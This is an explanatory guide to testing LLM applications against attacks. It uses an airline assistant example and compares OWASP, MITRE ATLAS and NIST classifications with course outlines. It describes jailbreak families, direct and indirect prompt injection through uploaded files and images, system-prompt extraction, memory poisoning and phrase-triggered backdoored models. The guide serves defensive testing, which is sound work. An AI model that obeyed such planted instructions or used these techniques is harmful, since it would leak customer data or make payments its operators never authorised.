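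The remaining entries cover failures that spread or that people miss: insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, human trust in an agent's confident explanations, and rogue agents, which act against their purpose or conceal what they do. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the list as based on real incidents rather than theory. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an incident for six of the ten entries, such as EchoLeak, an attack in which hidden prompts made an assistant leak data. They name none for identity abuse, messages between agents, cascading failures or human trust, so the claim is better supported for the other six.

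MITRE ATLAS sorts attacks by what the attacker does. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage, such as reconnaissance or getting data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The *AI Red Team Academy* counts 14 tactics and 66 techniques, but this count goes out of date quickly because MITRE keeps adding to the catalogue. EC-Council lists 23 techniques that its course teaches. Only four have "LLM" in their names, and many of the others are preparation, such as searching app stores and the target company's own websites. A tester who works only from OWASP's list could easily skip these steps, because that list covers weaknesses in applications.

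NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2) classifies attacks first by the attacker's goal. For generative systems, the goals are making the system unavailable (availability breakdown), making it behave as the attacker wants (integrity violation), extracting private information (privacy compromise), and getting around restrictions on harmful use (misuse enablement).

Suppose a dishonest travel agency books a ticket with its own card and sends the passenger an itinerary file. In the file, the agency hides an instruction for the airline's assistant to refund 200 dollars for the booking. When the passenger uploads the file to ask about luggage, the assistant refunds the money to the agency's card.

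| Classification | Sorts by | Where the refund belongs |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Weakness in the application | Prompt injection, and excessive agency because the tool paid without a further check |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Weakness in a system that acts | Agent goal hijack, then tool misuse |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacker's technique | LLM Prompt Injection, then AI Agent Tool Invocation |
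| NIST AI 100-2 | Attacker's goal | Integrity violation, by way of indirect prompt injection |

If the hidden text had asked for the passenger's booking reference instead, the NIST label would change to privacy compromise, but the first ATLAS technique would stay the same. If a staff member had carelessly approved the refund, the attack would be the same, but the excessive agency label would fit much less well and human trust in the agent would become relevant.

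The labels also suit different readers. A developer can act on "excessive agency" by restricting the tool, and the people who monitor the system can use the two ATLAS techniques to decide what to log. "Integrity violation" is too broad for either job, but it helps a manager see that the tests so far have covered improper payments and not leaks.

This is another possible explanation for the missing prompt injections. An airline that discovered the refund would see the payment first and might never find the hidden text, so it might report only that its assistant had paid out money improperly. Someone classifying that report would reasonably choose excessive agency. If this happens often, some prompt injections seem to be missing because OWASP's data lists them under another heading, not because good defences stopped them.

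The 2026 edition has an appendix that maps its ten entries to nine other frameworks. According to Invicti, these include ATLAS, the Agentic Top 10 and two NIST documents, but not NIST's AI 100-2. A team that wants to report its findings by the attacker goals in AI 100-2 therefore has to do the mapping itself.

### What five syllabuses cover

The next table shows whether five published outlines cover each of the ten entries, plus bias and languages other than English. Four of the outlines appeared in the comparison of courses, and the fifth is for Coursera's *Secure AI*, a four-hour course in three modules. "Yes" means the outline names the topic or an attack that belongs to it. "Partly" means it names only a narrower version of the topic, or a tool that deals with it. A general reference to the OWASP list does not count.

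| Category | OffSec AI-300 | EC-Council COASP | *AI Red Team Academy* | Microsoft 101 | Coursera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Excessive agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Supply chain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Unbounded consumption | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
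| Misinformation | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Hidden context exposure | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Improper output handling | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Bias | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Languages other than English | No | No | No | No | No |

An outline shows what a provider chose to advertise. An instructor may cover more, and a "yes" could mean a whole day or one slide. EC-Council, for example, gives runaway costs a single line in its module on agents.

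Every course teaches prompt injection, although OffSec teaches it only as part of attacking agents. Jailbreaks are nearly as common. Learn Prompting's masterclass is listed in the training catalogue of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, with prompt injections and jailbreaks as its examples of threats. The three longest courses in the table also cover the supply chain, poisoning, retrieval and excessive agency. The two shorter ones mostly cover what an attacker can do by supplying text, which is sensible for a beginner but leaves out most of what could go wrong with the airline's refund tool.

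EC-Council has the widest coverage because its modules name each entry in the 2025 OWASP list. OffSec's outline omits four of the ten entries, although its training partner Ensign InfoSecurity promises engagements "mapped to MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP LLM Top 10" in *OffSec AI-300*. That may only mean that each exercise has an OWASP label, so a buyer should ask which entries have no exercise.

Misinformation is probably missing so often because it doesn't need an attacker. A course that trains people to break in has no obvious place for an exercise in which students ask an airline's chatbot fifty honest questions about baggage and check the answers against the airline's rules. Microsoft's series does not list misinformation, and the *AI Red Team Academy* comes closest when it says that garak, an automated scanner, can detect invented answers. Cost exhaustion does need an attacker and is easy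 to demonstrate, but labs that run on a small free model have no bill to run up. This may explain why the Academy leaves out cost exhaustion and teaches only how to copy a model through mass queries.

OWASP's list has no entry for bias, which comes up as a consequence of other faults. Infosecurity Magazine mentions it among the possible effects of prompt injection. A course built on the list therefore omits bias unless its authors add it. EC-Council includes two fairness-testing programs among its tools, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, but none of its learning objectives mentions fairness. At the Black Hat security conference, Microsoft's red team teaches *AI Red Teaming in Practice*, which gives "Responsible AI" faults equal standing with conventional software faults and attacks specific to AI. Microsoft's free video series has no episode on "Responsible AI" faults.

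None of the five outlines mentions languages other than English, although Microsoft's testers once got an application to expose its internal functions by writing in a language with little training data. Course authors would have to teach language as a variation on every test. A better list of weaknesses would not be enough, because translating a prompt injection into Tagalog doesn't change its category. The airline could start by repeating its most successful English attacks in the languages its passengers speak, and then ask the honest baggage questions in those languages too.

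### What a course built on the 2025 list has to change

All but the first two category codes changed meaning between 2025 and 2026, so they are easy to get wrong. LLM06 changed from excessive agency to unbounded consumption, and LLM07 changed from system prompt leakage to misinformation. Slides, exam questions and report templates should therefore give the year with every code. Old reports should keep their old labels, or a comparison of this year's findings with last year's will show changes that never happened.

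Most existing attack exercises can stay, but several need extending. A lab that ends when the student extracts the system prompt should continue until the student has also extracted the tool descriptions and used them. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* already offers labs under the new name and counts retrieved policy text and tool descriptions as hidden context. Prompt injection needs at least one exercise with an image or a recording, and one in which the planted instruction stays in memory and takes effect in a later chat. For unbounded consumption, students should measure the cost of a conversation as well as the number of messages.

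Misinformation needs its own exercise, in which a wrong answer leads to a wrong action. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant invents a critical fault and files a ticket, and an engineer spends hours looking for the fault. In the airline's lab, the assistant could misread a help page, wrongly conclude that a flight qualifies for compensation, and pay the customer. The student would have to trace the payment back to the assistant's mistake, which nobody planted.

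Improper output handling fell to tenth place, but cutting it from a course to save time would be a mistake, because OWASP widened the entry in the same edition. The airline's chat window makes links clickable, and if it also loads images automatically, the assistant could send a booking reference to an outsider without the passenger clicking anything. The ranking covers language model applications in general, so it is a poor guide to how much time testers of one application should spend on each entry.

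Courses that cover tools and memory also need the agentic list, which EC-Council already includes among its references. Excessive agency can link the two lists. A student would first find a tool with too much access, then work out how an attacker could redirect the agent that uses it.

The 2026 edition also changes when an exercise should end. It advises developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and instead to build the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" when someone fools the model. In many labs, the student wins as soon as the model obeys the planted instruction. A course that follows the new advice would start there and ask the student to find out how much money the assistant can pay out, and whose bookings it can read, before something other than the model stops it.

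## How do attacks through prompts and context work, and how are they tested?

Software splits everything in the context window into tokens, the short fragments that the model reads and predicts, so the airline's instructions and an uploaded itinerary reach the model as one sequence. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p ∥ d), where F is the model, p the developer's prompt, and d the outside data, and ∥ joins the two texts end to end. An attacker can put instructions into d.

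Parameterised queries prevent this problem in databases because the database works out the structure of the command before it fills in the user's text. If somebody enters a database command as a surname in the airline's booking search, the database just looks for a passenger with that surname.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why developers can't copy this repair. SQL, the language of database queries, has a grammar that lets a program tell code from data, but natural language does not. "Please refund this booking" is an instruction when a customer types it to the assistant, but only data when it appears in an email the customer wants translated.

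### Why labels do not create a boundary

Applications usually use markers to show whether each part of the input comes from the developer, the user or a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) measured how much these markers affect the model's internal state. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five different roles. They used these passages to build a probe, which estimates from the model's internal state which role the model attributes a passage to. Since only the markers differed, the probe could only pick up their effect.

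When a text's style conflicted with its marker, the style had more influence on what the probe detected. Injected text that imitated another role registered inside the model as that role and gained its privileges. The text's position and a plain statement about who was speaking could have a similar effect. An attacker can choose all of these. A line in an itinerary that reads like airline policy might therefore influence the model more than text labeled as a customer's document should.

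*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove mathematically that attacks cannot be perfectly prevented in models that represent instructions and data in the same internal space, unless something enforces a separation between them. Even if the proof is right, it rules out only a guarantee of prevention, and would still allow a model that fails once in a million attempts.

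OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* has separate tests for direct injection, indirect injection, leaks of sensitive data and disclosure of the prompt, even though these problems have a common cause. Separate tests make sense because each attack requires different access and a different fix. Most of the tests can use a canary, which is a harmless marker, such as a made-up code word, that proves an attack worked if it appears in the wrong place.

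### Direct injection

An attacker needs only the chat box for a direct injection. The survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) credits the researchers Perez and Ribeiro with dividing these attacks by aim. In goal hijacking, the attacker replaces the task the developer set. In prompt leaking, the attacker gets the model to reveal the developer's instructions.

A canary test for goal hijacking needs a developer's rule that the customer can try to overturn. Asking the assistant to say a strange word proves little, because customers are allowed to ask for that. The airline's testers could add a rule to a test copy of the system prompt that the assistant should write "heronlake" only after a member of staff has approved a refund. The word stands in for the payment, so no money moves. A tester then plays a customer without approval and tries to get the assistant to write the word,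 for example by claiming to be a supervisor or saying that the rules have changed.

If the assistant writes the code word "heronlake" as if staff had approved the refund, the attack has succeeded. If the assistant refuses but quotes the rule containing the code word, that is prompt leaking, and a program that only searches for the word would wrongly count it as a hijacking.

CrowdStrike's *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* lists more than 185 named techniques, both direct and indirect. A tester who collects exact wordings will always be behind, so it is more useful to learn the families, such as false authority or a pretended change of task, and to write new examples for each application. Filters that block known phrases have a similar problem because, as David C points out, there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

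Training a model to prioritize the system prompt makes direct injection less likely to work, and a check in ordinary code protects the refund itself. But code can't easily check everything the assistant says. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide to testing methods, gives the example of a customer talking a car dealership's chatbot into quoting a price. How serious this is depends partly on whether the quote is legally binding. The airline would have the same problem if its assistant promised compensation in writing.

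### Jailbreaking

A jailbreak also requires only access to the chat box. Safety training makes a model likely to refuse requests similar to those used in training, so the attacker changes the request until the model is less likely to refuse it. OWASP's list of testing methods includes role play, hypothetical scenarios, personas, encoded text and escalation over several turns.

In role play, the user gives the model a character or a story, as the supposed thriller writer did. The instruction to stay in the story then conflicts with the model's training to refuse, and the model sometimes follows the instruction. Hypothetical scenarios work in much the same way.

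Re-encoding changes the form of a request but keeps its meaning. The user might write in a cipher, with unusual spelling, or in a language that is rare in the training data. A filter that matches plain words misses the request, and safety training may have included few examples in that form. The attack works only if the model can decode the text.

In a gradual-pressure attack, the user starts with a harmless question and asks for a little more with each message. Each reply becomes part of the input for the next, so the model is continuing a conversation in which it has already gone along with the user. A limit that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth, so sending a thousand one-line attacks to the airline's assistant reveals very little about what a customer could do over a long conversation. OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends testing single messages and long conversations separately.

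For a harmless test, the airline could tell a test copy of its assistant not to reveal the recipe for an invented in-flight soup. The tester then tries each family of attacks in turn. An attack succeeds only if the reply contains the soup's secret ingredient, so getting the assistant to play a ship's cook is not enough.

Asking for a soup recipe tests the airline's policy but not the model's safety training, because developers didn't train the model to refuse soup recipes. To test the training, the team needs to request something that the model would normally refuse but that does no harm in a closed test, perhaps an abusive letter to a fictional passenger. A person or a second model has to judge the result, because no single word marks a letter as abusive. For dangerous topics, the severity of a failure also depends on how easily users could find the same content elsewhere.

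The usual fixes are more safety training and filters on inputs and outputs. An output filter can catch a forbidden answer however the user disguised the question, unless the answer is also encoded. It may also miss content that the model reveals piece by piece over several replies.

Stricter filters can make an application less helpful to honest customers. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes tests of whether an application has become too cautious to be helpful. An assistant that refuses every question about guns would do very well in a jailbreak test, but it would fail passengers who have good reasons to ask how to pack a hunting rifle. The team should therefore test the assistant on a set of such honest questions before and after each repair.

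### Indirect injection

An indirect injection requires the attacker to control something the application will read, and a user to do something that makes the application read it. David C describes a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter never sees the line, and the candidate doesn't need an account on the system.

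*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that attackers often have to write the malicious text without knowing the system prompt or how the application processes its input. This is less of an obstacle at the airline because its assistant is public. The dishonest travel agency can buy a cheap ticket, upload drafts as an ordinary customer until one works, and then send that one out. David C also expects attackers to need practice, and advises developers to watch for failed tool calls as an early sign. The agency's failed drafts might appear in the airline's logs weeks before there is a victim.

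Attackers can also hide instructions in images and audio, which some models accept directly and process in the same context as text. An attacker could print an instruction in pale grey across a photographed medical certificate, or speak it in the background of a recording. An ordinary text filter can inspect the instruction if the airline first converts the image to text, but not if the model receives the image itself, so the team needs a separate test for each kind of upload. The team can keep the same canary by putting a request for a code word in the image and counting the attack as successful if the word appears in the answer as requested.

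More capable models aren't necessarily safer from these attacks. *Data Security in Large Language Models* notes that larger models are better at following instructions, which also makes it easier for attackers to embed instructions in data. Newer models may have had more training against such attacks, so an upgrade could make the airline's application more or less vulnerable. The airline would have to repeat its tests to find out.

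The simplest fix is to mark outside text as data, and David C says even putting it inside XML tags can help. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also describes separators, role labels and written warnings as useful, but not as a hard security boundary.

Another approach limits what the assistant may do while outside text is in its input. David C repeats a suggestion from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, the assistant could answer questions about an agency's itinerary but could not pay a refund in the same chat. The rule would inconvenience a customer who uploads a medical certificate to claim a refund, and staff would have to handle those cases. It also wouldn't stop text in the itinerary from making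 the assistant give the customer false information.

### The code-word test from upload to answer

The airline's tester makes a two-page itinerary with ordinary flight details. On the second page, in normal black print, the tester includes an instruction for any assistant that reads the file to end its answer with a code word. The tester supplies the word in two halves, "saffron" and "kite", to be joined together. Because the complete word "saffronkite" appears nowhere in the file, the assistant can't produce it just by copying a passage.

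The tester opens a new account, so that no stored note from an earlier test can interfere, and uploads the file through the website as a customer would. The tester then asks how many bags the ticket includes, which the second page also states, without mentioning the code word. The attack succeeds if the answer on the screen ends with "saffronkite".

| Stage | What happens to the planted sentence | What the tester checks |
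|---|---|---|
| Upload | The website accepts or rejects the file | The file is in the airline's storage |
| Extraction | Software turns the pages into plain text, usually losing colour and font size | The extracted text includes the sentence |
| Selection | The application chooses passages that fit the question | The chosen passages include the sentence |
| Assembly | The application joins the passages to the system prompt and the question | The logged input includes the sentence |
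| Generation | The model writes an answer | The unfiltered answer ends with the code word |
| Display | Filters check the answer and the page shows it | The customer's screen shows the code word |

OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending test documents through the same route as real documents, because pasting the planted text straight into the model's input would skip the filters and the document search. It also recommends confirming that the planted text reaches the model before judging whether the model acts on it.

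The tester also needs to run the same itinerary without the planted sentence. If the assistant still writes "saffronkite", something is wrong with the test. The tester also needs to check that the answer about the bags is correct in every run, because an assistant that ignored uploaded documents would never write the code word but would be useless to passengers.

If the code word appears, the application has failed the test. One clear failure is enough to prove that somebody who controls an uploaded document can change what the assistant tells a customer, but it doesn't show how often the attack works or whether a document could trigger a refund. The model may follow a harmless instruction but not one about money, or the refund tool may have its own check. The team has to test refunds separately, with the pretend ledger.

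The application passes if the code word doesn't appear, but what that shows depends on where the instruction was stopped. If the extraction software drops the second page, the model never receives the instruction, so the test hasn't shown whether the model would follow it. The airline might lose this accidental protection as soon as it installs better software. If the logged input contains the instruction and the model doesn't write the code word, the test shows only that the model did not follow this wording in these attempts. If the model writes the word and a filter removes it, the model has followed the instruction, and only the filter protected the customer.

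Even a pass by the model itself covers only one kind of request. A model might ignore a request for a nonsense word because it looks out of place in an itinerary, but still follow one that seems to belong there, such as a line telling it to recommend the agency's paid luggage service. The next test cases should therefore deliver a more plausible request by the same route. The tester can then try putting the request in white print or an image, and compare the stages again.

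### Exposure of hidden context

The system prompt is text in the context window, so a model can repeat it like any other text. An instruction to keep it secret is just more text in the same window. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes how Stanford student Kevin Liu used a short prompt to get Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions.

SecureFlag counts hidden context as exposed when somebody infers or reconstructs it, even if the assistant never quotes it. For example, a customer could ask the airline's assistant for refunds of 150, 190 and 210 dollars in separate chats and work out the refund limit from the replies.

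For the test, the team puts one code word in the system prompt and a different one in the description of the refund tool. If either word appears in a reply, the tester knows which part has leaked. The code words also help the tester tell a real leak from plausible instructions the model may have invented, which won't contain the right word. But a reply that translates or paraphrases the real instructions may leave the word out, so the tester should also compare suspicious replies with the original text.

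Such a leak can be harmless. If the airline's prompt only asks for a polite tone and repeats the refund policy from its website, a customer who extracts it gains nothing. Many developers would dismiss the risk for this reason, and OWASP accepts much of their argument. SecureFlag, which bases its page on OWASP's entry, rates exposure anywhere from informational to critical, depending on what the text contains and how far the application relies on keeping it secret.

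The objection is weaker for prompts that contain more than instructions about tone. In one of SecureFlag's examples, the hidden instructions name an internal customer tier, and an attacker uses the name to pose as a high-tier customer. In another, the attacker learns only the tools' names and settings, which provide specific targets for later attacks. Meiri (2026) writes in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, written for the security company Akamai, that attackers increasingly map an application's logic, tools and safeguards before they exploit anything. Akamai sells a firewall for AI applications, so it has an interest in this view, but the claim is plausible because competent intruders usually survey a target first.

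OWASP advises presuming that hidden context is discoverable and therefore keeping secrets out of it, which makes this argument much easier to settle. The airline can give its testers the full system prompt and tool descriptions on the first morning. If they can then get a refund that they couldn't get before, the airline has relied on secrecy and should repair the refund check. If they can't, the leak was probably close to harmless.

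Some teams add a filter that blocks replies containing long stretches of the system prompt. This stops exact copies but not a summary in French. Removing passwords and moving permission checks into code helps more, but some hidden context has to remain. For example, the model needs the name and settings of a refund tool to use it. SecureFlag suggests giving the model only the tools each task needs, which limits what one conversation can reveal.

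### Disclosure of sensitive information

Sensitive information can leak from many parts of an application. OWASP's list of places to test includes the model's training data, the conversation history and retrieved documents. Leaks can also happen without an attacker. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they typically begin when users enter sensitive data by accident and the application later exposes it to others.

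An attacker who wants somebody else's data must get it into the model's input or hope that the model memorised it in training. At the airline, the most direct way would be to ask the booking tool for another passenger's record. The team can test this with two invented passengers, Ana and Ben. It puts a made-up phone number in Ben's booking, logs in as Ana, and tries to get the number by guessing Ben's booking reference, claiming to be his wife, or asking about earlier chats. The attack succeeds if Ana receives Ben's number.

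The planted number matters because a general pattern would also match harmless text. In an example from OWASP AI Exchange, the tester asks for a person's phone number and the program checks the reply for any series of digits. On an airline's website, that check would flag every flight number and departure time.

IMDA considers public benchmarks unsuitable for this category because what an application can leak depends on the data it can access. A benchmark written for a bank wouldn't include a passenger's request for a wheelchair, which reveals something about the passenger's health. IMDA's tests also cover helpfulness, so the tester should check that Ana can still see her own booking.

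Respan (2026), a vendor of testing software, reports that OWASP's 2026 entry also treats logs, the values that a model sends to tools, and records of the model's reasoning as places where data can escape. For example, the assistant might refuse to tell Ana the number after the booking tool has already copied it into a log that an outside contractor can read. If the contractor had no right to it, the airline has disclosed Ben's data even though Ana learned nothing. The tester should search all of these records, as well as the replies, for the planted number.

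A common repair is a filter that removes phone numbers and similar patterns from replies. It can miss a number that the model writes out in words, and it may remove the airline's own helpline number. A better repair is to have the booking tool check in code who has logged in and return only that customer's records. Ben's number then never enters Ana's chat, so no prompt can extract it from there.

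The permission check doesn't cover data from training, and it can't stop data the customer is allowed to see from going to the wrong place. In the travel agency attack, the passenger is logged in and allowed to see the booking reference, so the check would approve the look-up. The assistant would then put the reference into a link to the agency's site. To catch this, the tester has to plant a canary in the passenger's own booking and look for it in outgoing links.

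## How do attacks through retrieval, tools and surrounding software work, and how are they tested?

A language model can only produce text. When the airline's assistant pays a refund, the model writes a request that names the refund tool, a booking and an amount, and ordinary software reads the request and moves the money. The software would do the same if a hidden instruction or a misread help page had led the model to write the request. The damage therefore depends largely on what the software allows a request to do.

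### Excessive agency

An application has excessive agency if a faulty output can lead it to take a damaging action, whatever caused the fault. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives three usual causes:

- **Too many functions.** The airline bought its refund tool from a payment company, and the tool can also change which card receives the money. The assistant never needs this function, but a hidden instruction could use it. OWASP also warns about tools that developers tried out, dropped and left connected.
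- **Too many permissions.** The booking look-up only has to read records, but it connects to the database with an account that can also change and delete them.
- **Too much autonomy.** The assistant pays up to 200 dollars without anyone's approval.

Removing one cause is sometimes enough to prevent an attack. In OWASP's example, an assistant that summarises email uses a tool that can also send messages, and a hostile email causes the assistant to forward private mail to the attacker. A tool without a send function, a read-only login, or a rule that the user must press "send" would each prevent this.

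Voters' views matched the incident data on this risk, but not on prompt injection. According to Help Net Security, both indicate that agents are where damage is occurring.

Testers can check access limits without fooling the model. OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending tool requests straight to the software that controls access. At the airline, a tester logs in as Ana, an invented passenger, and asks the refund tool for 201 dollars, then requests a refund on the booking of Ben, the other invented passenger. The access log should show two refusals, and the pretend ledger should show no payment. If the 201-dollar refund goes through, the limit existed only in the system prompt. This test takes minutes and should give the same result every time because no model is involved.

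### The confused deputy

Computer security has an older term, "confused deputy", for a program that someone tricks into using authority that person lacks. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which translated code into a form the machine could run, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

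Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and could not specify which one it was using. Blocking the billing file's name would not have protected the other sensitive files in the directory. His solution was to use capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and grant access to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file could not make the compiler access it.

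The airline's assistant has the airline's authority to pay refunds and takes requests from customers who lack that authority. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but can't reliably stop a model from acting on the wrong person's text. He says that, at worst, an injection lets an attacker do anything they could do with direct access to the model's tools. A tester can therefore estimate the possible damage from the list of tools before writing any prompts.

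Hardy's solution works for part of the airline's problem. When Ana logs in, the website can issue a token that covers only her bookings, and the look-up tool can require that token. Refunds are harder. Ana has no authority to pay herself, so a token with only her rights would block every refund, including those the airline owes her. The airline has to decide in code when a refund is due, or ask a member of staff.

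According to Constantin, Steve Wilson of OWASP recommends a similar combination of read-only tools, requests made under the user's own identity, a checkpoint that enforces policy between the model and other software, and human approval for anything hard to reverse.

### Poisoned documents and leaks between customers

An uploaded itinerary affects the customer who uploads it, but a help page can affect anyone whose question leads the search software to select it. If the airline lets partner hotels edit their own help pages, a dishonest partner, or someone who has stolen a partner's password, could put instructions into the chats of customers who have never heard of the hotel.

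To test this, the team uses a partner account to add a page to a test copy of the site. The page is about hotel shuttle buses and has a request for a code word in the middle. The team then asks a hundred ordinary questions about bags, delays and refunds. The retrieval log should show which passages the software selected for each question, so the team can count how often the planted page reached the model. The team can't get this count from the replies alone, because the model may receive the request and ignore it.

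OWASP AI Exchange adds three checks that a team could easily forget. Testers should place the text in pages that are unlikely to rank first as well as in those that are likely to, since search software sometimes selects unexpected passages. They should also try forging a page's author or date, in case the application favours a page labelled "head office". They should then delete the page and confirm that it has left the search index and any stored copies, because the assistant might otherwise keep using it. The main control outside the model is to have staff approve partner edits before they enter the index.

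Retrieval can also leak data if all customers' uploads are in one index and the software fails to filter them by owner. To test for this, the team uses Ben's account to upload a medical certificate containing a made-up phrase, then searches the index directly with Ana's login. If the search returns Ben's passage, the application fails the test. As OWASP AI Exchange points out, it fails even if the model declines to use the passage, because the data has already crossed the boundary between the two customers. A tester who read only the assistant's refusal would wrongly record a pass. The search software should filter by owner before the model receives anything.

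Someone with a stolen backup of the index may be able to reconstruct the original text from the embeddings, which are lists of numbers, so OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing for that separately. The airline should guard the index as carefully as the certificates.

### What a planted help page could cost

Suppose the planted page includes a policy that any customer who reports a delay is owed a goodwill payment of 200 dollars, with an instruction for the assistant to pay it at once. Each payment is within the assistant's limit. The assistant handles 3,000 chats a day, the page reaches the model in 5% of them, and the model pays in 20% of those. The result is 3,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 30 improper payments a day, or 6,000 dollars. If the airline takes ten days to notice, it loses 60,000 dollars. The attacker may gain nothing, because the money goes to ordinary customers.

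| Control | Improper refunds a day | Loss in ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 200-dollar limit on each refund | 30 | $60,000 |
| Cap of $200 a day for each customer | 30 | $60,000 |
| Cap of $2,000 a day for the whole assistant | At most 10 | At most $20,000 |
| Staff approve each refund and wrongly pass 5% | 1.5 on average | $3,000 |
| Staff approve each refund and wrongly pass 50% | 15 on average | $30,000 |

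The cap for each customer does nothing here, because the refunds go to different people. It would help against a single customer who repeatedly asked for the same refund, so a team that tested only that attack might think the airline was safe.

The cap for the whole assistant limits the loss no matter how well the attack works, but it also blocks legitimate refunds once the day's limit is reached. It may be most useful as an alarm. If staff investigate the first time the assistant reaches the cap and find the page that day, the loss is 2,000 dollars. OWASP lists rate limits and logging as measures that don't prevent excessive agency but reduce the damage, partly by giving people time to notice.

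Human approval works better than the cap if staff wrongly approve fewer than a third of the improper refunds. That share depends on what the approval screen shows. If it shows only the assistant's summary, which cites a help page that promises 200 dollars, a careful employee could approve nearly all of them. The screen should show the flight record and the source of the rule. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing the approvers too, for example with claims of urgency or so many requests that people stop reading them.

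With both controls, the loss stays at 3,000 dollars if staff are careful and can't exceed 20,000 if they aren't. The airline could run the whole chain in its test copy, then check the retrieval log for the planted page, the tool log for the refund request, and the pretend ledger for any payment. It could also use these records to replace the invented 5% and 20% with measured rates.

### Corrupted memory

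The planted page stops working once staff remove it from the index, but an instruction already saved in the assistant's memory can keep working. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims a user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the claim as a preference might leak all future ones.

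Yang and colleagues built 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and messaging, and ran them with five memory systems. In each run, they added hostile text to a single tool result, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. They recorded whether the text entered memory, whether the software retrieved it in later sessions and whether the agent acted on it. All five systems were vulnerable, to very different degrees. The false information could also spread, because an agent that acted on it might store a new note about what it had done, and that note would remain even if the original were deleted.

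Two other studies suggest that an agent's vulnerability depends on both the design of its memory and the choice of model. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that the agent HERMES was much more vulnerable than another agent, OpenClaw. HERMES loads stored notes into every new session automatically, while OpenClaw retrieves them only when the agent calls a search tool. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents to plant false memories about a user. GPT-5.5 stored them in up to 99.8% of cases, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 15 of the 200 samples in the part of the test about agents' actions. Once the software had retrieved a false memory, agents took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model.

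These rates depend heavily on the set-up. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) argues that the inventors of an earlier attack, who claimed to get text into memory more than 95% of the time, mostly tested it in idealised or controlled settings. The airline should test its own assistant and measure each stage separately, as Pulipaka and colleagues did with theirs. If the assistant stores a false note in 10% of attempts, the software later loads it in 50% of chats, and the model follows it in 80% of those, the whole attack works about 4% of the time. A team that tested only the whole attack might see no success in twenty attempts and miss that the last two stages offer little protection.

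For a harmless test, the tester uploads an itinerary stating that this customer likes booking summaries to end with "marblefinch". The tester asks about luggage, closes the chat, and asks for a booking summary in a new chat the next day. The first reply will probably look normal, so the tester compares the stored notes before and after the first chat, then checks whether the software added the new note to the second chat's input.

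The airline can limit the damage by letting the assistant store only a few fixed items, such as a seat preference, and only after the customer confirms them on the website. The airline should also record which file or message each note came from, so staff can find every note from a bad document. It should not treat any stored note as approval for a refund.

### Output that other software trusts

In one form of improper output handling, the airline's chat page treats the model's reply as web code, so a script in the reply could run in the customer's browser. In another, the booking search pastes the model's text into a database command, so an attacker could use the model to deliver the SQL injection that the airline's web forms already block.

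To test the database, a tester only needs to ask for the booking of a passenger called O'Brien. SQL uses the apostrophe to mark where text ends, so software that pastes the name straight into a command will usually cause a syntax error. The assistant may apologise and say it can't find the booking, but the error appears in the database log. Parameterised queries fix this fault.

Data can also leak in a less obvious way, through images that the chat page loads automatically. An image's web address can include extra text, such as a booking reference, and the browser sends the full address to the server that hosts the image. The customer might see only a broken image. To test for this, the tester sets up a server, gets the test assistant to include an image from it with a code word in the address, and looks for the word in the server's log. The chat page can prevent the leak by loading images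 only from the airline's own servers, whatever the model writes.

### Compromised models and components

Other people built most of the airline's application. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the supply chain includes outside models, training data and adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour) as well as ordinary software packages. An attacker could tamper with one of these or replace it with a malicious version. A tampered model might behave normally until a customer uses a particular phrase, and then approve any refund.

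The testers don't know the phrase, so they are unlikely to find this by chatting with the assistant. They can instead test how the airline accepts components. If the airline runs its own filter model, they change one harmless byte in a copy of the model file and submit the copy for installation. The installation system should compare the copy's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the approved one, then refuse the file and record the refusal in the installation log. If the system accepts the altered file, the assistant will probably give the same replies as before, so nobody would notice the change by reading them.

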